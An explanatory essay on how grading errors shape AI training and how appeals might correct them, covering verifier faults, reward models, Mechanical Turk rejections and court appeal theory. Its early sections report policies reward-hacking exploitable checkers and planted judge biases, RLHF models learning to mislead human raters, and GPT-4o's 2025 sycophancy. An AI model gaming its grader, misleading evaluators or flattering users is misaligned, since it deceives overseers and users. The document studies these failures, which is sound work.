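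Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a trigger, calculate the advantage that an exact checker would give each one, and average the results. The number is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

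| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase that tends to appear in bad answers ruins the model. In the first row, the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. A phrase that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common as they do, even if it is fairly rare at first, and the model then stops improving. A rare phrase that tends to appear in bad answers usually dies out before the model can exploit it. Similarly, a version of Qwen that had already been post-trained was immune to the "python" fault because it never wrote the word.

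A developer could calculate conditional advantage before training by regrading a sample of the policy's answers, but would first have to guess what triggers the grading errors. The error rate alone can be a poor predictor of how training will go. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted wrong numbers to only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but training went worse, probably because the model learned to shift its answers toward that side.

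Graders can fail in the same way even when nobody planted their faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judging model was susceptible to stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But some systematic false acceptances stay harmless. Training on the original, incomplete MBPP tests raised the recorded reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems. The false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps, which suggests that the policy found no general way to cause them.

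### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The evidence for this is strong when the errors are false acceptances that a model can exploit. Qwen lost 3 points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points when it accepted only answers with a particular word. Egashira and colleagues saw the same stalls and collapses with three training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

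The same experiments show the opposite pattern for false rejections. Rejecting half of OLMo's right answers at random lowered its score by 13.5 points, whereas rejecting those with the formatting mark lowered it by half a point. A policy can learn to avoid a consistent mistake but not a random one. Egashira and colleagues write that random noise delays training without much effect on the final result, which fits Qwen but not OLMo. OLMo might have recovered with longer training, although developers can't extend training indefinitely.

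The rate of exploitable errors also matters. When the "python" fault accepted bad answers only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The survey's claim is therefore best read as a warning about the worst outcomes. Training can collapse only if the errors have a certain structure, but the harm a given fault does still depends on its rate.

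### How a rater's habit becomes the model's

When people compare answers, their choices train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Random and systematic errors affect the reward model differently. Suppose one answer should score two points higher than another, so that careful raters choose it 88% of the time. If they also click the wrong button in 10% of cases, the recorded share falls to 80%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.4 points. The gap shrinks, as it does with J, but the better answer still scores higher.

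When raters share a bias, the reward model learns it as part of the score. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The labels don't record why they chose it, so the model learns to add 0.41 points for flattery (the natural logarithm of 60/40). It then adds this bonus to flattering replies on every subject, including subjects the raters never saw.

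Training can turn this mild preference into near-constant flattery. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies its starting odds of flattering by e^(0.41/β). Starting from even odds, a β of 1 gives a policy that flatters 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. A β of 0.1 gives 98%. Developers choose a low β so that the model can learn more from the reward, but this also makes it learn more of the flattery.

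Pan and colleagues show that if ρ is the chance that a label on a given kind of answer is wrong, the reward model's average training loss on those answers is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the right label plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones. If labels are either good or bad, the reward model will therefore learn the mistake wherever ρ exceeds one half, even if few labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

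Lv and colleagues tested how much a reward model's overall accuracy matters. They trained policies on open-ended requests with reward models that agreed with human choices 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' replies. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by about 25%. The 65% model also gave most replies nearly the same score, so its mistakes may not be the only reason its policy did worse. People who judged the replies broadly agreed with GPT-4o, but this kind of comparison can't reveal a bias that the judges share with the reward model.

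Bias against a dialect is one example. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for the African American Language texts and often scored them lower. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language.

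The study examined only reward models, so we have to infer what a policy would learn from them. In an extreme case from Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still became good at arithmetic. A policy whose replies in a dialect score badly could likewise stop using the dialect without scoring lower on most tests. The false rejection rate would then fall because few dialect replies would be left to reject, and a later audit of the policy's own answers would miss the problem.

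Raters can also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Training made persuasive wrong answers more common because raters accepted them, even though nobody had intended to teach the models to mislead.

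Those models are now old, and later experiments have mostly used models instead of people as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Judges that did reason were harder to exploit, but the policies trained on them wrote answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as a reference. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies found six of them after 68 to 478 steps. They took longer to find biases less related to the task.

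### The 2025 sycophancy update

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

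The evidence for this explanation is limited. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the new signal but kept the other changes. Those changes included better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of a user, and OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made the flattery worse.

Users' ratings had misled OpenAI twice, since it also relied on users' reactions to decide whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Automated tests looked good too, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It noticed the problem within two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In an earlier and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI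 promised to change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from flattery. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The ratings probably recorded accurately what users enjoyed. They were false acceptances only by OpenAI's standard, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Appeals would have been unlikely to catch them, because a user who likes being flattered has no reason to contest a thumbs-up. The expert testers' doubts came closest to a useful second review, and they were more about the model's general manner than any particular grade.

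### Which errors are worth paying to correct

When grading errors are random, the main alternative to correcting labels is to train for longer. If a grader accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, J is 0.8, and training takes about 1.25 times as many steps as with a perfect grader. Halving both error rates raises J to 0.9 and reduces the multiple to 1.11, which saves 11% of the training steps. If reviewing the grades costs more than those steps, the developer should usually just train for longer. Correction is worth more when the model tolerates noise poorly, as Llama did, or when a KL penalty or a fixed budget would prevent the model from catching up later. A short run with deliberately flipped grades would show how sensitive a particular model is to noise.

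Exploitable false acceptances are the most urgent errors to catch, because more training makes them worse. The developer doesn't have to catch them all. The experiment with the "python" fault suggests that rejecting half of the bad answers that contain a trigger may be enough to stop the policy from exploiting it. Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect checker for only some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten got the models past most of the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required it for one step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the fault has gone.

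Wrong answer keys and shared rater habits come next. They rarely ruin a model, but neither longer training nor more labels from the same source will remove them, and one correction can fix many grades. The harm from systematic false rejections depends on what the policy would have to change to avoid them. The developer can leave the fault alone if the policy only has to drop a formatting mark, but the fault is worth correcting if the policy would have to abandon a dialect, even when accuracy doesn't fall. If the grader rejects every answer in some field, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing in that field.

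Appeals don't suit this order of priorities well, because they will mostly bring in false rejections, including some of the systematic ones that deserve attention. Exploitable false acceptances, the top priority, have to be found through audits and test answers written to fool the grader.

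## Checking the graders' own work: lessons from crowdwork rejections

Developers who pay people to grade a model's answers also have to judge the graders, and how they do so can change the labels. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic hired some of its early raters, left a long record of what happens when clients can reject finished work and workers can't appeal. It ran from 2005 to September 30, 2026. According to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), more than 500,000 workers had once signed up, and their tasks ranged from surveys to AI training.

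### How rejection worked

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients called requesters posted small tasks at a fixed price, often a few cents. Workers chose tasks and submitted the results, and the requester had 30 days to approve or reject each one. Amazon told workers that it played no part in these decisions. Requesters could keep rejected work without paying for it. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, the percentage of their tasks that requesters had approved. Many requesters accepted only workers with ratings above a set threshold.

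*Turkish Judge* (Cohen, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2020) explains that requesters could reject work for any reason, and that a worker's only recourse was to email the requester. Requesters rarely read or answered these emails, because the time it took to read one was worth more than the disputed payment.

Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and not to penalize workers for honest mistakes or unclear instructions, but Amazon did not require this. It later required a message with each rejection, though workers had long complained of messages that gave no reason beyond "invalid". Requesters could not withhold pay without harming a worker's rating, according to *Can I Decline a Worker's Submission Without Rejecting Their Work?*, a help page from CloudResearch, a company that managed studies on the platform.

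The lower rating could hurt a worker far more than the lost pay. Suppose a worker had 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and a requester rejected a batch of 100. The worker's rating would fall to 90.9%. To get back to 99%, a common threshold, the worker would need another 8,900 approvals in a row. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) estimated from workers' online posts that newer workers needed about 140 seconds per approved task. At that speed, repairing the rating would take about 350 hours.

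### What workers reported

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed comments from 391 US workers on eight parts of the platform's terms. Of the 1,092 comments, 437 (40%) concerned rejection. That share is inflated because two of the eight topics were about rejected work, and those two drew 303 of the 437. On the other six topics, workers brought up rejection in 134 of 734 comments (18%).

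The workers agreed that requesters should be able to reject careless work, but they objected to losing pay for other people's mistakes. One worker entered the code shown at the end of a survey, and the requester rejected it as an old code. Another lost pay for skipping a translation section that the task didn't contain. A third was told by the requester that he didn't know what he was doing, but he left the rejection in place. Some requesters reversed rejections when workers wrote to them, though workers more often described getting no response.

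These comments show how rejections went wrong, but not how often. McInnis and colleagues heard only from workers, 90% of whom rated their trust in the platform at or below the midpoint of the scale. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 69% of workers put unfair rejections among their top three grievances, but that figure doesn't show how often unfair rejections happened.

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, and 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they finished too quickly.

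Rejections were less prominent in workers' everyday complaints. *Understanding Worker Perception of Pay Fairness on Microtask Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Liu, 2026) used software to sort 14,553 task reviews into themes. Mistaken or unexplained rejections accounted for 9.0% of the negative themes, failed attention checks for 10.3%, and awkward or repetitive tasks for 21.3%. The figure for rejections may be too low, because a worker could review a task weeks before the requester rejected their submission. None of these studies regraded a random sample of submissions, so none can give the requesters' false rejection rate.

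### Mass rejections

The most damaging cases were mass rejections, in which a requester rejected all or most of a large batch. In August 2022, a requester called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks and rejected all the work without explanation, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review (2023). Amazon told workers that it couldn't get involved, and the requester later returned under a new name. Workers had checked the requester's record beforehand. The tasks looked safe because AI Insights had approved 99% of earlier work, according to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*.

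Both accounts come from people who campaigned for the workers, and neither includes the requester's side. Even so, a blanket rejection is poor evidence about any individual because it treats careful and careless workers alike, but the platform counted each one against the worker's rating.

In Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, workers asked Amazon to limit how many rejections from one requester could affect a worker's rating, for example to ten a day. With that limit, the worker in the earlier example would have kept a rating of 99.0% if all 100 rejections had come on the same day. The proposal would have protected workers' ratings without anyone having to decide whether the rejections were fair, but it wouldn't have recovered their pay for the rejected work.

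### The remedies workers and researchers built

Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman founded Turkopticon in 2008, while they were students, as a website and browser extension for reviewing requesters. Workers rated requesters on qualities such as fairness and promptness, and the extension displayed the ratings next to each task. This helped workers avoid bad requesters, but it couldn't reverse a rejection, and a requester could escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. Turkopticon later became an advocacy group. Its *Mass rejections are still very real* describes a mass rejection after which some workers got their approvals back and others didn't, and nobody told them why.

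TurkerView, another review site, launched a tool for disputing rejections in February 2020. A worker could explain the problem and attach two screenshots and a link to a video, as TurkerView's *Building Bridges* describes. The tool produced a case page for the requester, with instructions for reversing the rejection. If the requester was a researcher, the worker could also send the page to a university's ethics board. The tool made disputes easier to file and to grant, but TurkerView did not mediate, and the requester could refuse.

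Cohen and colleagues tried to remove the requester's main excuse, the time it takes to review a complaint. In their system, other workers read the rejected work, the requester's reason and the appeal, and voted on whether to overturn the rejection. They tested it on 98 simulated appeals from a simple text classification task, with five judges per appeal. They counted a rejection as unfair if at least 75% of the worker's answers were right.

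| Share of the worker's answers that were right | Appeals | Rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Half or fewer | 40 | 1 |
| 67% | 8 | 1 |
| 83% | 26 | 8 |
| 100% | 24 | 19 |

The judges overturned only two of the 48 fair rejections, although the researchers had worried that workers would side with each other. But the judges also upheld 23 of the 50 unfair rejections. In 18 of those 23 cases the worker had made some mistakes, so the judges may have expected more than 75% accuracy. The other five workers had made no mistakes. An appeal system therefore needs a stated standard for acceptable work as well as willing judges. This small test doesn't show how judges would handle tasks without clear answers.

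Requesters can also learn about faults in a task from appeals. While collecting their own data, McInnis and colleagues introduced a software bug, and 36 workers emailed them within minutes. The researchers withdrew the task, replied to everyone and ended the day with a better Turkopticon rating than they started with. Workers in their study suggested an appeal button for this purpose, since a requester who saw a sudden burst of appeals would know something was wrong with the task.

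### The case for rejecting work

Requesters had a problem with careless work. Huang and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rating of at least 97%, and still had to drop 59 of 207 survey responses as spam or incomplete. If requesters pay for every submission, some workers will do as little as possible.

In 2025, Hu and Zhao, in *Rejection Design for Crowdsourcing Platforms*, analysed this problem with a mathematical model. Workers differ in ability, spread evenly from 0 to a maximum S, and a worker of ability s who delivers quality q bears a cost of q/s. The requester accepts a share π of the submissions, starting with the best, and pays w for each. If π is 1, everyone gets paid regardless of quality, so nobody makes an effort. If π is lower and there are many workers, those with an ability above S × (1 − π) all deliver

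quality = w × S × (1 − π)

and the rest deliver nothing. For example, let w and S both be 1 and suppose the requester accepts 70% of submissions. The least able worker to get in has an ability of 0.3. For that worker, quality of 0.3 costs exactly as much as the task pays. Less able workers can't afford to match it, so more able workers have no reason to exceed it. If the requester accepts 90%, quality falls to 0.1.

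When rejections are free, the requester in this model does best by recruiting a huge number of workers and rejecting nearly all of them. Hu and Zhao therefore propose charging requesters a fee for each rejection, which makes the requester's best acceptance rate 2√(fee/S). If S is 1, the requester accepts 40% of submissions at a fee of 0.04 and 80% at a fee of 0.16. Above 0.25, the requester does best by accepting everything. They find that this fee serves the platform better than the common practice of setting a minimum acceptance rate and refunding requesters for rejected work.

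They also find that rejection makes workers better off as a group, because requesters are willing to pay more for better work. But they compare this with a market in which nobody makes an effort and requesters pay nothing, which is easy to improve on.

The model also assumes that requesters rank submissions by their true quality, which the workers dispute. Reviewing errors weaken the incentive to work carefully. Suppose a task pays 60 cents, and the reviewer rejects 10% of good work and accepts 20% of bad work. Careful work earns 54 cents on average and careless work earns 12, so being careful is worth 42 cents instead of the 60 it would be worth with error-free review. The incentive is multiplied by the factor J, here 0.7, just as a training signal is. If the reviewer's errors are systematic, workers can learn to exploit them, much as a policy does. Hu and Zhao also acknowledge that they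 left out requesters who reject work and use it anyway.

### Whether approval ratings predict quality

Kummerfeld tested whether the approval ratings produced by these decisions identified good workers. He divided workers into 15 groups by approval rating and number of approved tasks, and gave about 15 people in each group one of two language tasks. The harder task was to mark every mention of two particular people or things in a 244-word text. In every group with a rating below 99%, fewer than a quarter of workers reached an acceptable score on it. In a follow-up, 60 of 92 workers with a rating of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks reached an acceptable score.

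The other task was to rate how positive or negative short texts were. Workers with ratings below 99% again did worse, but more experienced workers didn't consistently do better, even among those with high ratings. With only 15 people in a group, a difference of 20 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single comparison. Of the people who opened the harder task, 657 left without submitting and 216 finished. Some of the better results may therefore come from experienced workers recognising and skipping tasks they would do badly.

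The ratings evidently carried some information, even though requesters could make mistakes. But a rating that works for choosing among thousands of workers can still be wrong about many individuals. A 99% threshold allows one rejection per hundred tasks, so one mistaken requester could push a newer worker below it. Kummerfeld warned that his findings might encourage requesters to set higher thresholds, which would make unfair rejections more harmful. When Huang and colleagues asked workers for a reasonable threshold, the median answer was 98%.

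### How fear of rejection could distort reward labels

Many crowdwork tasks have a right answer that a worker can defend, but when a rater compares two chatbot replies, the reviewer may have only another opinion. Suppose a rater thinks reply A is better but expects a 70% chance that the reviewer will prefer B, perhaps because it is longer. If the task pays 60 cents and the reviewer rejects every label they disagree with, the rater can expect to earn an average of 18 cents for reporting A and 42 cents for reporting B. Answering honestly costs the rater 24 cents on average, in addition to any damage to their standing.

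An appeal would reduce that cost. If appeals were free and the rater won half of them when A really was better, reporting A would earn 39 cents on average. Without an appeal, a rater who mainly wants to get paid will report what they think the reviewer expects, and the developer will record this guess as the rater's own preference.

Collecting more labels wouldn't solve the problem. If five raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. If all five instead give the answer they think the reviewer wants, and that answer is right 80% of the time, the majority verdict is also right 80% of the time.

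It is well documented that Mechanical Turk workers change what they do to avoid rejection. Huang and colleagues found that 41.5% of workers responded to minimum completion times by doing something else until enough time had passed. One worker told McInnis and colleagues about writing 50 characters more than the minimum to be safe, and another described spending hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections. Workers also avoided new requesters and tasks that were long or loosely defined, as much AI grading is.

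These examples concern the time and length of submissions, and none shows a worker reporting a judgement they didn't hold. The closest evidence in the same survey comes from a part about personal questions rather than labels, where 17.1% of workers said they would answer a question untruthfully if they feared that someone would use the answer against them.

### Evidence from today's AI raters

The Guardian reported in September 2025 on consensus meetings, where AI raters who had given different answers were supposed to agree on one. In some meetings, one rater pressed another to change their answers. This is more direct evidence than anything from Mechanical Turk, because the pressure affected the judgement itself, but it came from a colleague rather than the threat of a rejection. We also can't tell from such accounts how common the pressure is or whether the changed answers were worse.

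Seeing other people's reasons can help raters catch their own mistakes, as it did for Weber-Genzel's annotators. But those reasons were anonymous, so nobody could pressure the annotators into agreeing. A meeting held to reach a single answer favors the more forceful rater, whether or not that rater is right.

Poor working conditions make it harder for raters to resist. Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a report that the contractor Sama paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour to review violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to filter it out. The same article reports that Appen, another company whose workers give feedback on AI, dismissed six of them in 2023, apparently for organising. Weeks later, their union announced that they had been reinstated with back pay. A survey of 160 US data workers also covers their living and working conditions. Such evidence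 can show that raters have reason to fear losing their jobs, but it can't show that the fear changed any labels.

In 2026, some contractors lost their work for using AI to grade. This is a different way for a label to stop reflecting what a person thinks, with a simpler possible motive, since a model grades faster. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarization task. If several raters consult the same model, their labels will agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. These cases support some form of checking and sanction, but they also create a new need for appeals, because a manager can wrongly suspect a rater of using AI.

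Researchers have documented that workers adapt to avoid rejection, and journalists have documented pressure on raters to change their answers. The threat of rejection plausibly gives AI raters an incentive to misreport their preferences, but it is an inference that they do so often enough to affect a trained model. None of this evidence traces a label from a rater who feared rejection to a model's behaviour.

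### Choices for someone running a grading team

A team leader can start by separating the reasons for rejecting a label. A rater may have made no effort, misread the instructions or reached a different judgement from the reviewer. Amazon sensibly advises rejecting work only for lack of effort. Misreadings call for clearer instructions or training. When judgements differ, the reviewer should point to the part of the guidelines that the label contradicts. If there isn't one, they simply disagree. Explaining the purpose of the task may also prevent some mistakes. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 69.1% of workers said that knowing the purpose would help them with confusing questions. But raters could also infer from the explanation which answer the client hopes for, so it should describe how the labels will be used without suggesting a preferred result.

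Raters also need a way to dispute a rejection without relying on the goodwill of the person who rejected their work. The reviewer should be able to judge the case independently. The form can be short, with room for evidence and a list of common problems such as a broken link. Grouping disputes by task would let the leader spot a fault that affects many people. If the rater wins, the leader should restore the rater's pay and record, and separately check whether the training label needs to change. Who should be able to file a dispute, and what filing should require of them, depends on what the appeals are for.

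Pay is the hardest of these choices, because paying for everything encourages careless work, while paying only for agreement pushes raters to conform. One compromise is to pay for all work done with reasonable effort and check effort with occasional questions that have clear answers. Both Kummerfeld and Huang and colleagues recommend a short qualification task before the main work, so that the leader can select good raters and reject fewer labels later. This task should be paid and should test whether raters can justify a judgement, since testing whether they agree with the leader would just pressure them to conform earlier. A leader who still wants to reward accuracy could base bonuses on questions with known answers, not on disputed comparisons.

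The team should keep a rater's original label when someone overrules it, and record the new label, both people's reasons, and whether the change came before or after a discussion. Raters should submit their answers before any consensus meeting and be free to leave it without agreeing. The developer can then train on the agreed label and still have a record of the disagreement, or keep both labels if the guidelines allow both answers.

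A developer could also use these records to test whether raters repeat a reviewer's mistakes when their pay depends on agreement. It could randomly assign raters to two groups, paying one for every careful label and the other only when a reviewer agrees. Both groups would grade some pairs for which independent experts had already found the reviewer's usual preference to be wrong. If raters paid for agreement chose the reviewer's preferred answer more often on those pairs, the developer would know that its own checks were adding errors to the labels.

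## Deciding who may appeal a grade and what an appeal should cost

Every appeal takes up a reviewer's time. If appealing is free, people will contest many grades that were right, and if it is too hard, wrong grades will go unreported. Legal economists have studied the same problem in courts, and their best-known answer is to let the losing side decide whether to appeal and to make appealing cost something.

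### How a price can sort appeals

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argues that appeals let society use what losing parties know about mistaken decisions, since a loser often knows facts that the court missed and can tell whether it decided wrongly. The higher court reverses mistaken decisions more often than correct ones, so a wronged loser has more to gain from an appeal than a loser who deserved to lose. Appealing takes time and money, and at the right price only wronged losers appeal. The higher court can then spend its time on the cases that contain errors without searching for them.

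Suppose a reversal is worth R to the loser. Review reverses a mistaken rejection with probability p and a correct one with probability f, and an appeal costs c. A wronged loser expects to gain pR and a rightly rejected one fR, so the cost separates them when

fR < c < pR

If p is 0.8 and f is 0.1, an appeal has to cost between 10% and 80% of what a reversal is worth. For a worker trying to recover 60 cents, that is between 6 and 48 cents. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, states an equivalent condition and adds that a fee can restore it when appeals are too cheap, and a subsidy when they are too expensive.

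The judging model in the earlier example rejected 420 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of those rejections were mistaken. With the same p and f, the results depend heavily on who appeals:

| Grades reviewed | Reviews | Mistakes corrected | Correct rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 420 rejections, because appeals are free | 420 | 48 | 36 |
| The 60 mistaken rejections, because the price separates | 60 | 48 | 0 |
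| 60 rejections drawn at random | 60 | 7 | 5 |

Free appeals correct as many mistakes as priced ones, but they take seven times as many reviews and create 36 new false acceptances. This trade-off gets worse as mistaken rejections become rarer. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. The models and human solvers gave 18,866 different answers that were marked wrong. These were too many to check by hand, so the researchers reviewed the 532 unchecked answers that occurred at least six times. Only three deserved to be accepted. A reviewer who wrongly overturned 10% of correct rejections would have added 53 mistakes to the answer key while fixing two or three.

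Shavell prefers appeals to better trials partly because improving trials means spending more on every case. Improving human graders also means spending more on every grade, but improving a program doesn't. A developer who fixes a checker so that it treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal only has to do it once, and every later grade benefits. An appeal against a program is useful mainly because it can reveal such a fault.

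### When the reviewer draws conclusions from the appeal

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objects that Shavell treats judges as automatons. If only wronged losers appeal, a judge who wants to be right should reverse every appealed decision without studying it. But once losers expect this, those who were not wronged will appeal too, because they are just as sure to win, and the price of an appeal will no longer separate the two groups.

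Shavell had anticipated the problem and proposed that procedural rules forbid judges to treat an appeal as evidence of error. Schwartz replies that such a rule is not "subgame perfect", in the language of game theory, because a judge would have reason to break it once an appeal arrived. In his 1996 reply, Shavell says he asked teachers of civil procedure about this, and they agreed that a judge who cited the appeal itself as a reason would look unseemly and might give grounds for reversal.

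That is a claim about legal custom, and it doesn't answer the point about incentives. Cameron and Kornhauser (2005), in *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, describe a model in which judges do draw the inference. Review uncovers conclusive evidence with probability π and otherwise uncovers nothing, in which case the judge gives the appellant the benefit of the doubt. An undeserving loser then wins with probability 1 − π, so appealing doesn't pay as long as

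(1 − π)R < c

This is the earlier condition with f equal to 1 − π. If an appeal costs 30% of what a reversal is worth, review has to settle more than 70% of cases conclusively to deter all undeserving losers from appealing. If it settles fewer, some of them appeal, and judges reverse only some of the unsettled cases.

Schwartz's objection therefore matters most where review is weak. A reviewer can safely give appellants the benefit of the doubt in arithmetic, because a calculation settles nearly every case, but not when grading essays. Unlike a court, a developer can also mix appealed grades with others without telling the reviewer which is which, provided the appellant's evidence doesn't reveal it.

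### Whether losers know they were wronged

A fee discourages people who think their appeal is weak, but they may misjudge their case. Suppose an appeal overturns a mistaken grade with probability p = 0.8 and a correct one with probability f = 0.1, and a successful appeal gains the loser R. A loser who believes the grade was mistaken with probability q then expects to gain (0.1 + 0.7q)R from appealing. If an appeal costs 0.3R, anyone who puts q above about 29% will appeal. If most losers are that confident whether or not the grade was correct, the fee won't deter them.

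Social media users tend to think they were wronged when their posts are removed. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. The survey doesn't establish how many removals were mistaken, and some of the other 82% may have been unsure, but it gives little reason to think that people accurately judge decisions made against them.

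Others don't know why they lost. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) first tested their appeal system in a small pilot with people banned by Reddit moderators. Of the 34 who completed it, 11 said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the ban message normally gave a reason.

### A field experiment with effort as the price

The main AppealMod experiment took place in r/pics, a picture-sharing Reddit community with more than 29 million members. For four months in 2022, the software randomly divided 880 people who appealed a ban into two groups. One group messaged the volunteer moderators as usual. In the other, a bot first asked each person to fill in a form. They had to explain what they had done, say how they would behave in future, describe the rule in their own words and pick out the acceptable comments from a set of five. People who completed the form took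 a median of just under five minutes, and the moderators never saw appeals from people who left it unfinished.

| | Without the form | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals the moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share granted, of those they saw | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the number of appeals that needed review by 70% and tripled the share that succeeded. To see who had given up, Atreja and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the wording of a person's first message. The odds of finishing the form were 40% higher when the predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher. But according to the fitted model, about a quarter of people with almost no chance of success finished anyway, and about a third of those with an even chance gave up.

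Atreja and colleagues conclude that the moderators granted roughly as many appeals with the form as without it. The counts were 48 without the form and 42 with it, or 11.0% and 9.5% of everyone who appealed. That difference could easily be chance, but its margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the form could have cut successful appeals in half or increased them by nearly a quarter. The form also gave the moderators new information, which they said made appeals easier to decide. Some people may have won because of their answers on the form, which would hide the losses of others who would have won without it.

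A successful appeal in r/pics also didn't necessarily mean the ban was a mistake. One moderator said knowing the guidelines and promising to follow them was enough to get someone unbanned. The experiment is therefore good evidence that requiring a small effort selects people who are likely to win their appeals, but weaker evidence that it selects people who were wrongly banned.

### People who never appeal

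The burden of appealing also deters people who have a good case but little hope of success. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) reports the survey mentioned earlier, in which some social media users hadn't appealed because they didn't know how or expected no answer. Lyons and colleagues add that some platforms told users they could appeal but didn't explain how.

*Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study that West worked on, analysed a smaller collection of 161 reports that users had chosen to submit about removed posts and suspended accounts. Only four users had got their content or account back, and almost fifty said they had received no reply. As Shavell's theory predicts, one user didn't appeal after realising that the anatomical picture he had posted broke the rules on nudity. But in the 16 cases where Facebook had questioned a user's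 name, six users didn't appeal, and half of those six said they hadn't known that they could.

Doubting that an appeal will be answered has the same effect as lowering p. If a wronged loser thinks that only a third of appeals get a reply, the expected gain falls from 0.8R to about 0.27R. A cost of 0.3R, which would have separated the two groups perfectly, now deters both. The developer will receive no appeals and may conclude that the grades are correct.

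The same form can also burden some people more than others. Atreja and colleagues note that their form was in English and may have been harder for people with another first language. Five minutes is not long to spend on returning to a favourite community, but a worker who values their time at $7 an hour would use 56 cents' worth of it to recover 60 cents. With p at 0.8, even a worker who was certain they had been wronged would be better off starting another task, unless the rejection also threatened their approval rating.

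Lyons and colleagues describe how Australian administrative law lowers these barriers. Authorities tell people about a decision and how to request a review, and those affected can ask for a statement of reasons. A grading team could do the same and also answer every appeal. Telling people why they lost should improve the screen, because they can better judge whether the decision was mistaken.

### Fees, deposits and a first look

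Shavell (2010) argues in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that appellants tend to appeal too often from society's point of view because they don't pay for the court's time or the other side's lawyers. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail. The remedies he considers include fees and payments that depend on the outcome.

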